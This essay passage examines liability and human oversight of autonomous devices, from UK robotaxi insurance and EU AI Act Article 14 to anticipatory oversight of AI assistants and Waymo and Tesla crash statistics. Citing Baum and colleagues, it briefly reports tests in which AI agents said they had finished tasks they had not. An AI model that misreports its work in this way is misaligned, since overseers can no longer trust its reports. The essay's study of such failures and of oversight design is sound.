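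Deciding who is responsible will depend heavily on the car's records. Mondaq's *The UK's automated vehicles (AV) regime is moving into its next phase* (2026) describes establishing whether the system or a person was in control as fundamental to investigating claims. The government is considering requiring companies to keep the necessary data for 39 months, which covers the three years people have to bring an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the data.

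### Accidents under a safety driver

On 3 September 2026, Uber and the technology company Wayve began offering self-driving taxi rides in London, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. Under the 2018 Act, a car is driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the London law firm Anthony Gold, argues that a crash may fall outside the insurer-first rule if a safety driver has to supervise the car.

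A cyclist hit by such a taxi would then have to bring an ordinary claim, and the safety driver, who is there to protect her, could make it harder for her to get compensation. She might have to show that the driver had a reasonable opportunity to prevent the crash and missed it, or that the software was defective. If the driver had only half a second to react and nobody could find a defect, she might get nothing. If the same car had legally been driving itself without a supervisor, its insurer would have paid.

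This is a law firm's opinion, not a court ruling. The firm says the answer depends on the car's operating mode and the driver's duties, not simply on whether someone is in the seat. But if the firm is right, the law's distinction is the wrong one for the cyclist, whose injuries cost the same whether or not anyone was supervising. Parliament could make the insurer pay first in both cases and leave any dispute about supervision until afterwards.

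*Call for Evidence*, the insurance law firm DAC Beachcroft's response to the government, describes a similar gap. If a car loses its authorisation to drive itself, the 2018 Act no longer covers it, and liability for harm to others shifts from the insurer back to the operator. The firm wants the authorities to notify insurers when this happens, and wants a public register where anyone can check a car's status. A register would help the insurer, but cyclists and others on the road can't check a car's status before it hits them.

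### Funds and electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some categories of robot, bought by producers or owners. A fund would pay where no insurance existed. Unlike car insurance, which covers what drivers do, this insurance would take account of everyone who might be responsible, from the producer to the user. The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions.

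The Parliament also wanted the Commission to examine limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund. If this capped the mower company's liability at €10,000 per injury, the fund would have to cover the other €20,000, or the child's family would lose it. The Parliament said that victims should not receive less merely because a machine injured them, so a cap would be acceptable only if the fund could make up the difference. Even then, the company would have less reason to prevent serious injuries, because it would pay the same €10,000 for a lost hand as for a deep cut.

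The most unusual idea was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", at least in the long run, with legal responsibility for repairing any damage they caused. For the time being, the resolution put responsibility on a human. An electronic person could pay only with money that people had set aside for it, so the child's family would get nothing that an ordinary fund could not provide. A single party might be easier to sue, but the Parliament's proposed register would already link each robot to its fund and name the contributors. The mower company might also pay its contribution and then refer every complaint to the mower.

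### Choosing an acceptable level of risk

The best argument for giving society forward-looking responsibility is that neither the manufacturer nor the owner should decide alone what risk other people must bear. With a robotic lawnmower, the manufacturer profits from the sale and the owner gets her lawn cut, but the neighbours' child is also put at risk. A compensation fund does not settle how many injuries are acceptable.

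The British government has begun to make such a choice for cars that it may authorise under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In June it published a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), with ten draft safety principles. It proposes to keep to the Act's minimum, which is that the cars be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The average driver falls short of this standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart had also considered requiring cars to be as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, or only safer overall than the average driver.

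In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some people think it is too low for machines that never get tired, while others fear that a stricter standard would delay cars that might save lives. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that draft international rules also use the careful and competent standard. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports it on behalf of the technology industry, partly because it would help to keep Britain attractive as an early market, a reasonable commercial interest that pedestrians don't share. According to the press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), the public had until 9 September to respond. Parliament must approve the final version before it takes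 effect.

The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials are too small to produce enough data, and crash statistics arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise a car. For the mower, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a single miss to be 95 per cent confident that the software misses fewer than one crawling child in 10,000. A company could perhaps do that with dummies on a lawn, but a car meets far more kinds of situation.

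When a standard is set in words rather than numbers, no minister has to say how many deaths it permits. The 2024 Act partly makes up for this by requiring the government to publish an annual report on the cars' performance.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The neighbours' child did not buy a mower or respond to a consultation. Most risks that people impose on each other, including those of ordinary traffic, also lack the consent of everyone exposed to them, and a society that required it could hardly allow any. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition that no group's risk should rise is a more workable test.

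A device can reduce the total number of injuries and still fail this test. In the earlier example, ordinary mowers injured 100 people a summer and robots would injure 40. Suppose the 100 are 90 owners and 10 bystanders, and the 40 are five owners and 35 bystanders. The robots prevent 60 injuries overall, but injure 25 more bystanders. Owners have become safer partly by putting the children next door at greater risk, and compensating those children afterwards does not make this fair. Society would have good reason to demand better sensors or to ban mowing when children play outside.

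The draft principles for cars do not fully solve the problem. According to the consultation, better road safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but under the principle itself regulators need only avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. That leaves room for some increase, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition, read strictly, would rule out.

### When everyone shares the blame

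It is much harder to show that society is to blame for a particular injury. Society includes people who voted against robot mowers, people who have never heard of them, and the injured child. Most of them had almost no control over what was on sale. A minister who had read the tests with the dummy feet and then blocked a rule requiring better sensors would be to blame for that decision, but other citizens would not share the blame merely by living in the same country.

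Officials who set a reasonable standard after listening to the people at risk are not to blame for every accident under it. But on Kiener's view of answerability, they may still owe the parents an explanation of why the standard allowed a mower that could mistake an arm for grass.

Talk of shared blame is also convenient for anyone who would otherwise be blamed alone. The manager who overruled the tester could say that the public wanted cheap mowers and the regulator approved them. Even if both were true, he would be just as much to blame, because he knew about the crawling dummies.

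A public inquiry can make this excuse harder to use by establishing who knew what and when. For self-driving cars, the Department for Transport plans to appoint independent inspectors like those who investigate air, rail and marine accidents. They will look for causes, not assign blame, which may encourage engineers to speak openly. Parents who want someone punished may find that frustrating. Regulators and courts would have to decide separately whether anyone did wrong. If a similar inquiry into the mower found that a safety office had left six reports of cut hands unread for a year, the parents could ask the head of that office to explain.

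## Why keeping a human involved is argued to be a moral duty

An inquiry comes after an injury. Many people think the child was also entitled, before the injury, to have a person involved in what the mower did. Suppose the company removes the *ask* setting in an update after two years, because few owners use it and its messages cost the company €3 a year per mower.

If the *ask* setting was just a feature, the company could drop it when it stopped making money, and removing it only disappointed a few customers. A duty is something one person owes another, who can complain if it is neglected. If the company owed it to the neighbours to keep a person involved, it wronged them by removing the setting, however little the setting earned. Only the neighbours could release the company from that duty, so the owner couldn't do it by ticking a box.

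Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* criticises treating human involvement as something to add early and remove once a system becomes more capable. But some duties do end that way. A parent's duty to hold a toddler's hand near a road ends when the child can cross safely alone. Similarly, if a person is involved with a robot mower only to prevent injuries, the duty ends once the mower prevents them better by itself. A permanent duty to keep a person involved needs some further reason.

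### Somebody must be able to answer

The makers and users of a device owe an explanation to the people it harms, and they can give one only if somebody was involved closely enough to know what happened and why. Queen's University describes language models that summarise assessments of trainee doctors for the committees that decide on their progress. Benjamin Kwan, a neuroradiologist who studies these tools, wants a professor to stay involved. A trainee who fails can ask a professor for the reasons, but a system's score can look as if it merely followed the rules.

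However, a person can answer for a decision they took no part in. An engineer who tested the mower can explain its mistake better than an owner who tapped yes from her office. On Kiener's view of answerability, the company and the owner would owe the parents an explanation even if nobody had approved the run.

A defender of the duty can reply that an honest answer depends on earlier work. If nobody at the company thought about the confidence threshold, tested it or kept records, the company can tell the parents only that the software mistook an arm for grass. This reply is right, but it supports a different duty from the one *ask* was meant to fulfil. It supports a duty to do the work that makes an explanation possible, and most of that work happens before the mower leaves the factory.

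### Releasing a risk

Anyone who releases something dangerous has a duty to the people in its path to keep it under control. For example, nobody may roll a barrel down a hill towards a village and hope that it misses. The company and the owner therefore both have this duty to the child.

How much they must do depends on what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements:

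- the ability to set goals and to change them later,
- a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening,
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and
- parts whose own goals fit the overall goal.

Control also exists at different levels. An owner who can't choose which strip of lawn her mower cuts first has lost low-level control, but this hardly matters if the mower reliably keeps the lawn short without injuring her neighbours.

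This definition weakens the case for requiring a person to watch the device. On *alert*, an owner with four seconds to react lacks the capacity to protect a crawling child. A bumper that stops the blades on contact might protect the child better, even with nobody at home. Requiring complete control would also be too strict. Even a careful driver can have a burst tyre, so a rule against every uncontrolled risk would forbid driving.

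The duty to keep a human involved is more plausible if it requires control in proportion to the possible harm. Even then, a bumper on a robot mower is not enough, because when reports of cut hands arrive, somebody has to judge whether the balance between needless stops and injuries is wrong, and must be able to change or withdraw every mower. The company owes this to the neighbours for as long as its mowers are in use. That person may never watch a mower at work, and may look at the reports only once a week.

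### A decision by someone who grasps the stakes

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a judge owes a defendant, and a doctor owes a patient, a decision by a person who bears its moral weight. Bearing that weight means understanding what the decision will mean for the particular person's life, endorsing it as one's own and communicating it. This argument would apply even to a machine that never made mistakes. Susienka bases it on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve just for being human moral agents. A judge who reads out a sentence chosen by software doesn't show this respect, even if she would have chosen the same sentence.

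Susienka adds that software judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, whereas a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case. This overstates the difference, because doctors also rely on what happened to similar patients. But a good doctor can look for how a patient differs from the others, and she knows from her own life what it is like to be ill or afraid.

Susienka sees two problems with the compromise of letting the software recommend a decision and a person sign off on it. She doubts that people under pressure to work efficiently would often overrule the software, and she thinks the arrangement puts more distance between the person who decides and the person who has to live with the result.

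Susienka's argument is harder to defend when human judges don't bear the weight of their decisions either. A tired judge with 40 cases before lunch may barely look up. A defendant whose community has suffered from biased courts might reasonably prefer accurate software to a judge who looks him in the eye and gets it wrong. Susienka would let such people choose an AI judge, and she accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, but she argues that something is lost even then, and that a society should admit the loss and try to limit it. She could also reply that the tired judge is neglecting a duty he is able to fulfil, while software can't fulfil it at all. These are good replies, but they show only that there is a strong reason for humans to decide, and other reasons could still outweigh it.

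### Keeping moral judgment in use

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), argued that people acquire moral skill through practice, and that machines can deprive them of that practice. Susienka has a similar worry about people who hand over serious decisions. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should follow it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence may start to doubt the law behind it, a doubt that might not arise if software imposed the sentence.

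People might owe it to themselves to keep using their judgment. Duties to oneself are puzzling, though, because someone who can release other people from their duties to her could presumably release herself too. A duty to others is easier to defend. A father owes his children judgment that he hasn't allowed to decay, and Susienka thinks citizens owe each other active responsibility for the society they share.

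But most of what people delegate to devices involves little moral judgment. Someone who no longer has to mow the lawn may spend the afternoon with her mother, which is probably better moral practice. Tapping yes to 20 requests a day gives a person hardly any moral practice. Vallor thought technology could improve moral skills as well as weaken them.

Her defenders can answer that some chores involve more judgment than people notice. It takes tact and honesty to decide whose message to answer first, or how to turn down a lonely uncle's invitation. Someone who leaves all of this to an assistant for ten years may well become worse at it. That gives them a reason to write some messages themselves, but they don't have to approve every message the assistant writes.

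### From the courtroom to the thermostat

Some of these arguments are much weaker in an ordinary house. The need for someone to answer for harm and the duty to control risks apply to any device that can hurt people, including the mower. They apply only weakly to a thermostat whose worst mistake is leaving the house chilly for an evening. If a baby or a frail grandmother lives there, someone should set a minimum temperature, but nobody has to approve each change above it.

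Susienka limits her argument to decisions like those of judges, doctors and citizens. She excludes self-driving vehicles, partly because people in them often have no time to take back control. The mower's software doesn't detect the child, so it doesn't decide about the child as a judge decides about a defendant. But a manager who approves the sale, knowing that the mower will miss one crawling child in 10,000, is deciding something about other people's children, and he should understand what a cut hand means to a child. This extends the argument beyond Susienka's cases, because he has no special relationship with those children.

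Her argument can also apply to a thermostat. Suppose a landlord's system automatically turns down the heating of tenants who owe rent. This is a serious decision about particular people, made on behalf of someone with obligations to them. The tenants can at least demand that the landlord look at their circumstances himself, even if they would happily let the same model of thermostat run unattended in a house they owned.

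The same distinction applies to an insulin pump, although it is a medical device. A doctor owes the patient careful thought about whether to start treatment and which glucose level to aim for, but nobody owes the patient a human decision about each small overnight dose. Waking the patient to approve each one would be harmful.

Whole products are difficult to sort by risk. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) suggests full autonomy for low-risk routine tasks, human supervision for moderate risks and a human final say for high-risk operations. This scale is sensible for many purposes, but an insulin pump is risky because its doses matter, and requiring a human to approve each dose would defeat its purpose. The scale works better for individual decisions, such as the choice of glucose target, than for everything one product does.

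### Meaningful human control

If a person's presence is sometimes useless and sometimes unnecessary, the duty needs a better standard than a human in the loop. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose meaningful human control, a standard that began in the debate about autonomous weapons. They point out that a person in the loop may control the wrong part of the process, know too little, or press a button by reflex when a light comes on. That person may also be unable to respond in time or misunderstand what the machine can do.

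Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt an account of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. The version adapted for machines has two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
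- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for it.

Both conditions can fail in a car that drives very well. Suppose a car brakes for every pedestrian and always stays in its lane. Its owner has told it that she would rather arrive safely than quickly. It can get her home in 40 minutes by motorway, or in 46 minutes by a quieter road with half the risk of an accident. It takes the motorway, and would have done the same if she had asked for speed.

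Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, explain this kind of failure by placing reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons are close to a particular action, such as the reason to brake now. Distal reasons are more general, such as a plan for the whole journey. The car tracks proximal reasons but not the owner's wish, since changing the wish wouldn't change what the car does. She could watch the road all the way home without noticing anything wrong. According to a white paper on the website of the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, an update can make a vehicle extra cautious, with a low maximum speed and more distance from other cars. If her wish switched on such a mode and made the car choose the quieter road, the car would be tracking her wish.

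Tracing depends on who knows about the problem. Suppose an engineer knows that the car always takes the quickest route, but the company's terms make the owner responsible for everything. The owner accepts this because she believes the car is following her wish. Tracing fails because the person who understands the car's behavior is not the person responsible for it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this split also makes accidents more likely. If the engineer's team accepted responsibility for the choice of route, the car would pass the tracing test but still fail the tracking test, because the owner's wish would still have no effect on the route.

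Neither condition requires anyone to watch the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that a car that needs less human driving can be under more human control, if it responds to the plans of designers and policymakers as well as those of its driver. This is reasonable, since an owner who likes speed shouldn't be able to make the car ignore speed limits. It also means somebody has to decide whose plans count when they conflict.

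Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, raises the further difficulty that some reasons belong to everybody. The mower's owner, its engineers and a stranger on another continent all have a reason not to hurt a child. If the mower stops for children, it responds to a reason they share, so tracking can't show which of them is responsible for the mower. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer that the relevant reasons come from people's roles. The owner has to protect the child because they use the mower, and the engineers because they designed it. This rules out the stranger but leaves open how to divide responsibility between the owner and the engineers.

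### Rules for a personal assistant

Baum and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents that carry out long tasks. Their example is the head of a research group whose assistant sorts her messages, writes routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests. It handles dozens of items an hour. At 40 an hour, she would have 320 to approve in an eight-hour day. If each took 30 seconds, approvals would take two hours and 40 minutes and use up much of the time she wanted the assistant to save.

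She might also approve every item and still miss the main problem. Suppose the assistant declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a full calendar. Most of those meetings are with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising them one of her main duties and would object if she saw the pattern, but no single refusal looks wrong. A weekly total of declined meetings wouldn't show the pattern either.

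Baum and colleagues therefore want reactive oversight, in which a person steps in while the system works or in response to its results, to have a complement. They call it anticipatory oversight. The user sets rules, limits and conditions for asking beforehand, and reviews afterwards what the assistant did. Their name for what she writes is a normative agenda, and it contains four kinds of instruction. A family's agenda for a household assistant might look like this:

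- **Purposes.** Order the groceries and arrange appointments, and put health before price.
- **Limits.** Spend no more than €100 without asking, and never pass on medical information.
- **Considerations.** Grandfather lives alone, so his invitations matter more than they may seem to.
- **Conditions for asking.** Check with the family before using a new seller, when instructions conflict, or before turning down the same person for a third time in a month.

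The considerations are there because no family can write a rule for every case in advance, and a reason that usually counts in favour of an action may count against it in unusual circumstances. The conditions for asking bring a person back into the decision when the family has decided that this is worthwhile.

Once a week, the family reads what the assistant did. They may find that it postponed time with Grandfather twice to make room for the dentist, and realise they would rather have moved the dentist appointment. They add this to the agenda, and the assistant follows the new version the next week. By reviewing its decisions, they learn about their own priorities as well as the assistant's mistakes.

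To make this possible, the software must accept reasons and exceptions as well as flat rules. It must also keep records that are short and clear enough for the family to compare with the agenda, and apply changes reliably and promptly.

Baum and colleagues argue that a person's role gives her a duty to guard other people against certain harms, and that the agenda spells out what the role requires. For someone who delegates to an AI agent, they say, guarding against those harms consists in writing, checking and revising the agenda. They claim that someone who does this properly has fulfilled her duty rather than found a substitute for it.

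That last step is convincing for an assistant that acts only through messages and purchases, but less so for a mower, because an owner could write excellent rules, review every run, and still leave a gap in the hedge. Baum and colleagues could count the hedge among the conditions under which the mower works, but then the agenda would include almost anything a careful owner would do.

They also think people should postpone using software for high-risk purposes if it can't support this kind of oversight. They doubt that today's agents meet the requirements, and cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. A family can use a grocery assistant under looser requirements, but a manufacturer can't meet the standard for a dangerous product merely by adding a page where buyers type their preferences.

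### Answering without fault

Suppose the family wrote sensible rules and reviewed them every week, but the assistant still revealed a friend's illness in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, hold that the family owes the friend an answer. They call this strict moral answerability because it doesn't depend on fault.

Shoemaker, whose rival account ties answerability to a person's judgment, objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that people have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the family had no chance to respond when the assistant sent the message, but did have a chance to take precautions when they wrote and revised the agenda. Those precautions were a response to the reasons for protecting a friend's privacy.

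Shoemaker might say that a family which used this opportunity well has nothing left to answer for, but the friend doesn't know yet whether they did, and she has good reason to ask. The family can then justify what they did, or admit a shortcoming and give an excuse. They might also show that the assistant didn't cause the leak, or that preventing it was outside their role. If they can do none of these, they can acknowledge the harm and apologise. The friend is entitled to ask even if no engineer can reconstruct why the assistant sent the message. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether anyone owes her money.

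### Four ways for oversight to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure, which help show who is responsible for what. Suppose Grandfather hears nothing from the family for two months.

- **Specification failure.** The family never told the assistant that he mattered. They have to answer for this.
- **Translation failure.** The family wrote it down, but the software couldn't turn it into anything usable, or kept only a rule to answer his messages within a day. The company that provides the assistant has to answer.
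- **Compliance failure.** The software had the instruction in a usable form but didn't follow it. Again, the company has to answer.
- **Inspection failure.** Nobody noticed the pattern afterwards. The family has to answer if they didn't read the records, and the company if the records were unreadable.

Several of these failures can happen together, and specification failures can be hard to tell apart from translation failures. If the family's instruction was "be kind to Grandfather" and the assistant sent him a series of kindly worded refusals, the company will say the family was too vague, and the family can reply that the software should have asked what they meant. In doubtful cases, the company should carry more of the responsibility, because it knows how its software interprets instructions and it designed the screen where the family typed them.

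### Luck and the appearance of control

Two families may write the same agenda with equal care, but only one may have a friend whose situation it doesn't cover. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal doesn't remove this kind of moral luck. It matters less whether the assistant happens to act well on a given day and more whether the agenda happens to anticipate what comes up. Critics may worry that bad luck will then look like a fault, because after any accident someone can say the rules were inadequate.

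Baum and colleagues reply that answerability doesn't depend on how things turn out, and that a family has an excuse if it couldn't reasonably have thought of the missing case. This protects the unlucky family from unfair blame. In practice, though, only that family will have to explain itself, because nobody questions the rules of a family whose assistant has done no harm.

Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that written rules and regular reviews could create an illusion of control, which they call oversight theatre. A company might produce both for show, and a family might click through its weekly review without reading it. They answer that their requirements make oversight theatre easier to recognise, because a list of rules without reasons is suspicious, and so are reviews that never look for patterns. They add that people remain answerable whether or not they completed these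 steps.

They admit that none of this prevents the illusion. Their reply works best in an organisation where somebody checks that people read the records, and nobody does that in a household. They also say that a person without support will fail at such a demanding task even if the software is good. A company that sells assistants to households should therefore supply careful default rules and short, readable summaries, and shouldn't treat the buyer's silence as approval.

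### Countdown vetoes

Some smartwatches sound an alarm when they detect a hard fall. If the wearer doesn't respond, the watch starts a countdown and then calls the emergency services, so her silence counts as permission. She can cancel the call, but she doesn't have to approve it. This puts her on the loop, and by Chiodo and colleagues' test it is only trivial monitoring.

The arrangement is still a good one, because an unconscious person can't tap yes. Suppose one in ten wearers who don't respond needs help, a needless call causes 5 units of harm, and a missed emergency causes 1,000. The expected harm is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5 units, from calling and 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 units, from not calling. The wearer also chose the watch and can turn the function off, so she has exercised some control beforehand.

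The same design is much worse for a shopping assistant that tells its user it will buy a €600 flight in 60 seconds unless she cancels. If she doesn't answer, she is probably driving or asleep, so her silence doesn't show that she wants the flight. Missing a bargain will usually harm her less than buying a flight she can't use, so the assistant should wait unless she has told it in advance to buy at that price.

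A countdown would be even worse for the mower. If the mower sent the owner a picture of something by the hedge and drove on after 30 seconds without a reply, her silence would not show whether the thing was an arm. Only the owner could veto the move, but the child would bear the consequences. The mower should stay where it is until someone answers, even if that leaves the lawn half cut. The manufacturer chooses what happens when nobody responds, so it is responsible for that choice.

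### UNESCO and the EU AI Act

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which isn't legally binding, asks member states to ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to people or existing legal entities. It allows people to hand over control in limited contexts, provided the decision to do so remains theirs. It also says that, as a rule, people shouldn't leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions such as automatic emergency braking and insulin pumps that adjust doses overnight, both of which are easier to defend if a person has set the limits beforehand.

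Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour,
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much,
- interpret its output correctly,
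- decide not to use it, or override what it has done, and
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. Nothing in this list requires a person to approve every action. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight fits Article 14 and may even be necessary for agents, because intervening in individual actions isn't effective. They leave open whether an agent that can't support such oversight would break the law.

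The article covers few household devices. It normally covers an insulin pump that uses AI to set doses, because European law requires an outside body to assess such medical devices before sale. The Act leaves cars largely to the rules for approving vehicles. An assistant that buys groceries isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and an ordinary thermostat wouldn't normally count as high-risk either. Whether the article covers a robot mower also depends on European machinery law, which has its own requirements for software that performs a safety function.

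The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including insulin pumps.

Even then, the buyer of a pump will have no legal duty to oversee it. The Act requires deployers, meaning those who use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to competent people, but it does not count anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. This is sensible, because a patient cannot supervise her own treatment while asleep. But it means the manufacturer has to design controls for a person who may have no training, no colleagues and no legal obligation to check them.

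## Why full automation is argued to be the better moral choice

The owner of an insulin pump has no legal duty to watch it, and if it doses better than she would, watching it may do her little good. Some writers go further about devices that endanger other people, arguing that once such a device is safe enough, it is wrong to insist on keeping a human involved.

1. People whose activities put others at risk owe them the safer of the options reasonably available.
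2. Past some level of performance, a device working alone is safer than a person doing the same task.
3. Past some level, which may be higher, it is also safer than the same device with a person supervising it.
4. So beyond that level, a rule that requires a human driver or supervisor costs lives.

Premise 3 needs its own evidence, because a supervisor can cause accidents as well as prevent them. Suppose a fleet of automated cars would crash 100 times a year by itself. Attentive supervisors prevent 20 of those crashes but cause five by grabbing the wheel when the car is driving well, which leaves 85. If their attention lapses and they prevent only three while still causing five, there are 102 crashes, two more than without supervisors.

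A rule requiring human supervision might lead to more deaths even if the supervisors were attentive. Suppose ordinary cars would crash 300 times over a distance in which unsupervised automated cars would crash 100 times, and half of all drivers won't switch to an automated car unless they can read or sleep in it. With the rule, half of the driving stays in ordinary cars, and there are about 193 crashes. Without it, everyone switches and there are 100.

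### Sparrow and Howard on human drivers

Robert Sparrow opposed AI-directed weapons, but in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), he and Howard argue that human driving should become illegal once driverless cars are safer for third parties. They reason that a person who drives would then put others at needless extra risk, as a drunk driver does. They also argue that selling driverless cars is unethical until the cars are safer than human drivers.

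Sparrow and Howard's argument rests on the claim that people may have a right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to risk other people's. They cite public support for laws against drink-driving and passive smoking. They also admit that traffic law tolerates a lot of avoidable risk, since lower speed limits would save lives. Premise 1 therefore can't mean that everyone must always choose the safest option. It is more plausible when the safer option requires little sacrifice, and for most commuters, being driven to work would be a small sacrifice. Enjoying driving is a weak reason to endanger pedestrians.

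Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to add to the pressure for full automation. An injured cyclist might sue a driver for taking over from a safer system, or sue a manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel at all. Courts would then assign responsibility for intervening, whereas they now usually ask why the human failed to intervene. Because existing cars last about a decade, Sparrow and Howard think the most likely law would require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual controls.

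All of this depended on a level of safety that, as Sparrow and Howard acknowledged, cars had not reached in 2017. They took no position on when cars would reach it. They also had in mind a car that could drive both in cities and on paved country roads with nobody paying attention, so a service that drives well in parts of a few cities meets only part of that condition.

### Driverless fleets

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Insurance companies fund it, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Praises Automatic Rear Braking While Condemning Partially Automated Driving*. It studied crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, so the researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have taken to the police.

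Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles in the same areas. Waymo's rate was therefore roughly 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.1. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at their overall rate, so a single crash could reverse the result.

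*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, which is evidence that the cars don't avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit them.

Waymo publishes figures for a much longer distance, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death (about three instead of about 58). Waymo funds and carries out this analysis, but it uses crash reports filed with the federal regulator, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The comparison group is all human drivers in the same areas, weighted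 towards the streets where Waymo drives most. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

The human drivers include people who are drunk and people in old cars, so the comparison may not apply to someone buying a new car with emergency braking. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in this study injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of the newest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

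Empty cars explain more of the gap in injuries, because a driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint that covers several companies, found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes Jang compared for severity, 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured somebody, against 66 per cent of human-driven ones. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, which closed about two-fifths of the gap.

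That analysis concerns only how bad crashes are, so it can't show how often the cars crash. Waymo can also reasonably point to airbags, which go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82 per cent too. Empty trips add miles, but at that rate the taxis would have to drive more than five times the distance they replaced before they caused as many such crashes.

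These results strongly support premise 2 for city streets like those in the studies. They are much weaker evidence for premise 3, because nobody compared the same cars on the same routes with and without a supervisor. Waymo's cars can also request help from a human agent in unusual situations. Waymo says an independent audit still found the cars to be autonomous, and the agent doesn't watch the road as a driver would. But because these cars had people on call, the results support removing the driver more clearly than removing all human involvement.

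### Tesla's supervised cars

Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Tesla claims that cars using it have seven times fewer major collisions, roughly those that set off an airbag. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), the claim is based on 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles, or one every 5.1 million miles.

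The ratio depends on the comparison group. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the figure for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives a figure for Teslas without them.

| Compared with | Miles per major collision | Advantage of FSD |
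|---|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate for all US vehicles | 699,000 | 7.3 times |
| Teslas driven by hand, no active safety features | 855,000 | 6.0 times |
| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.1 million | 2.4 times |

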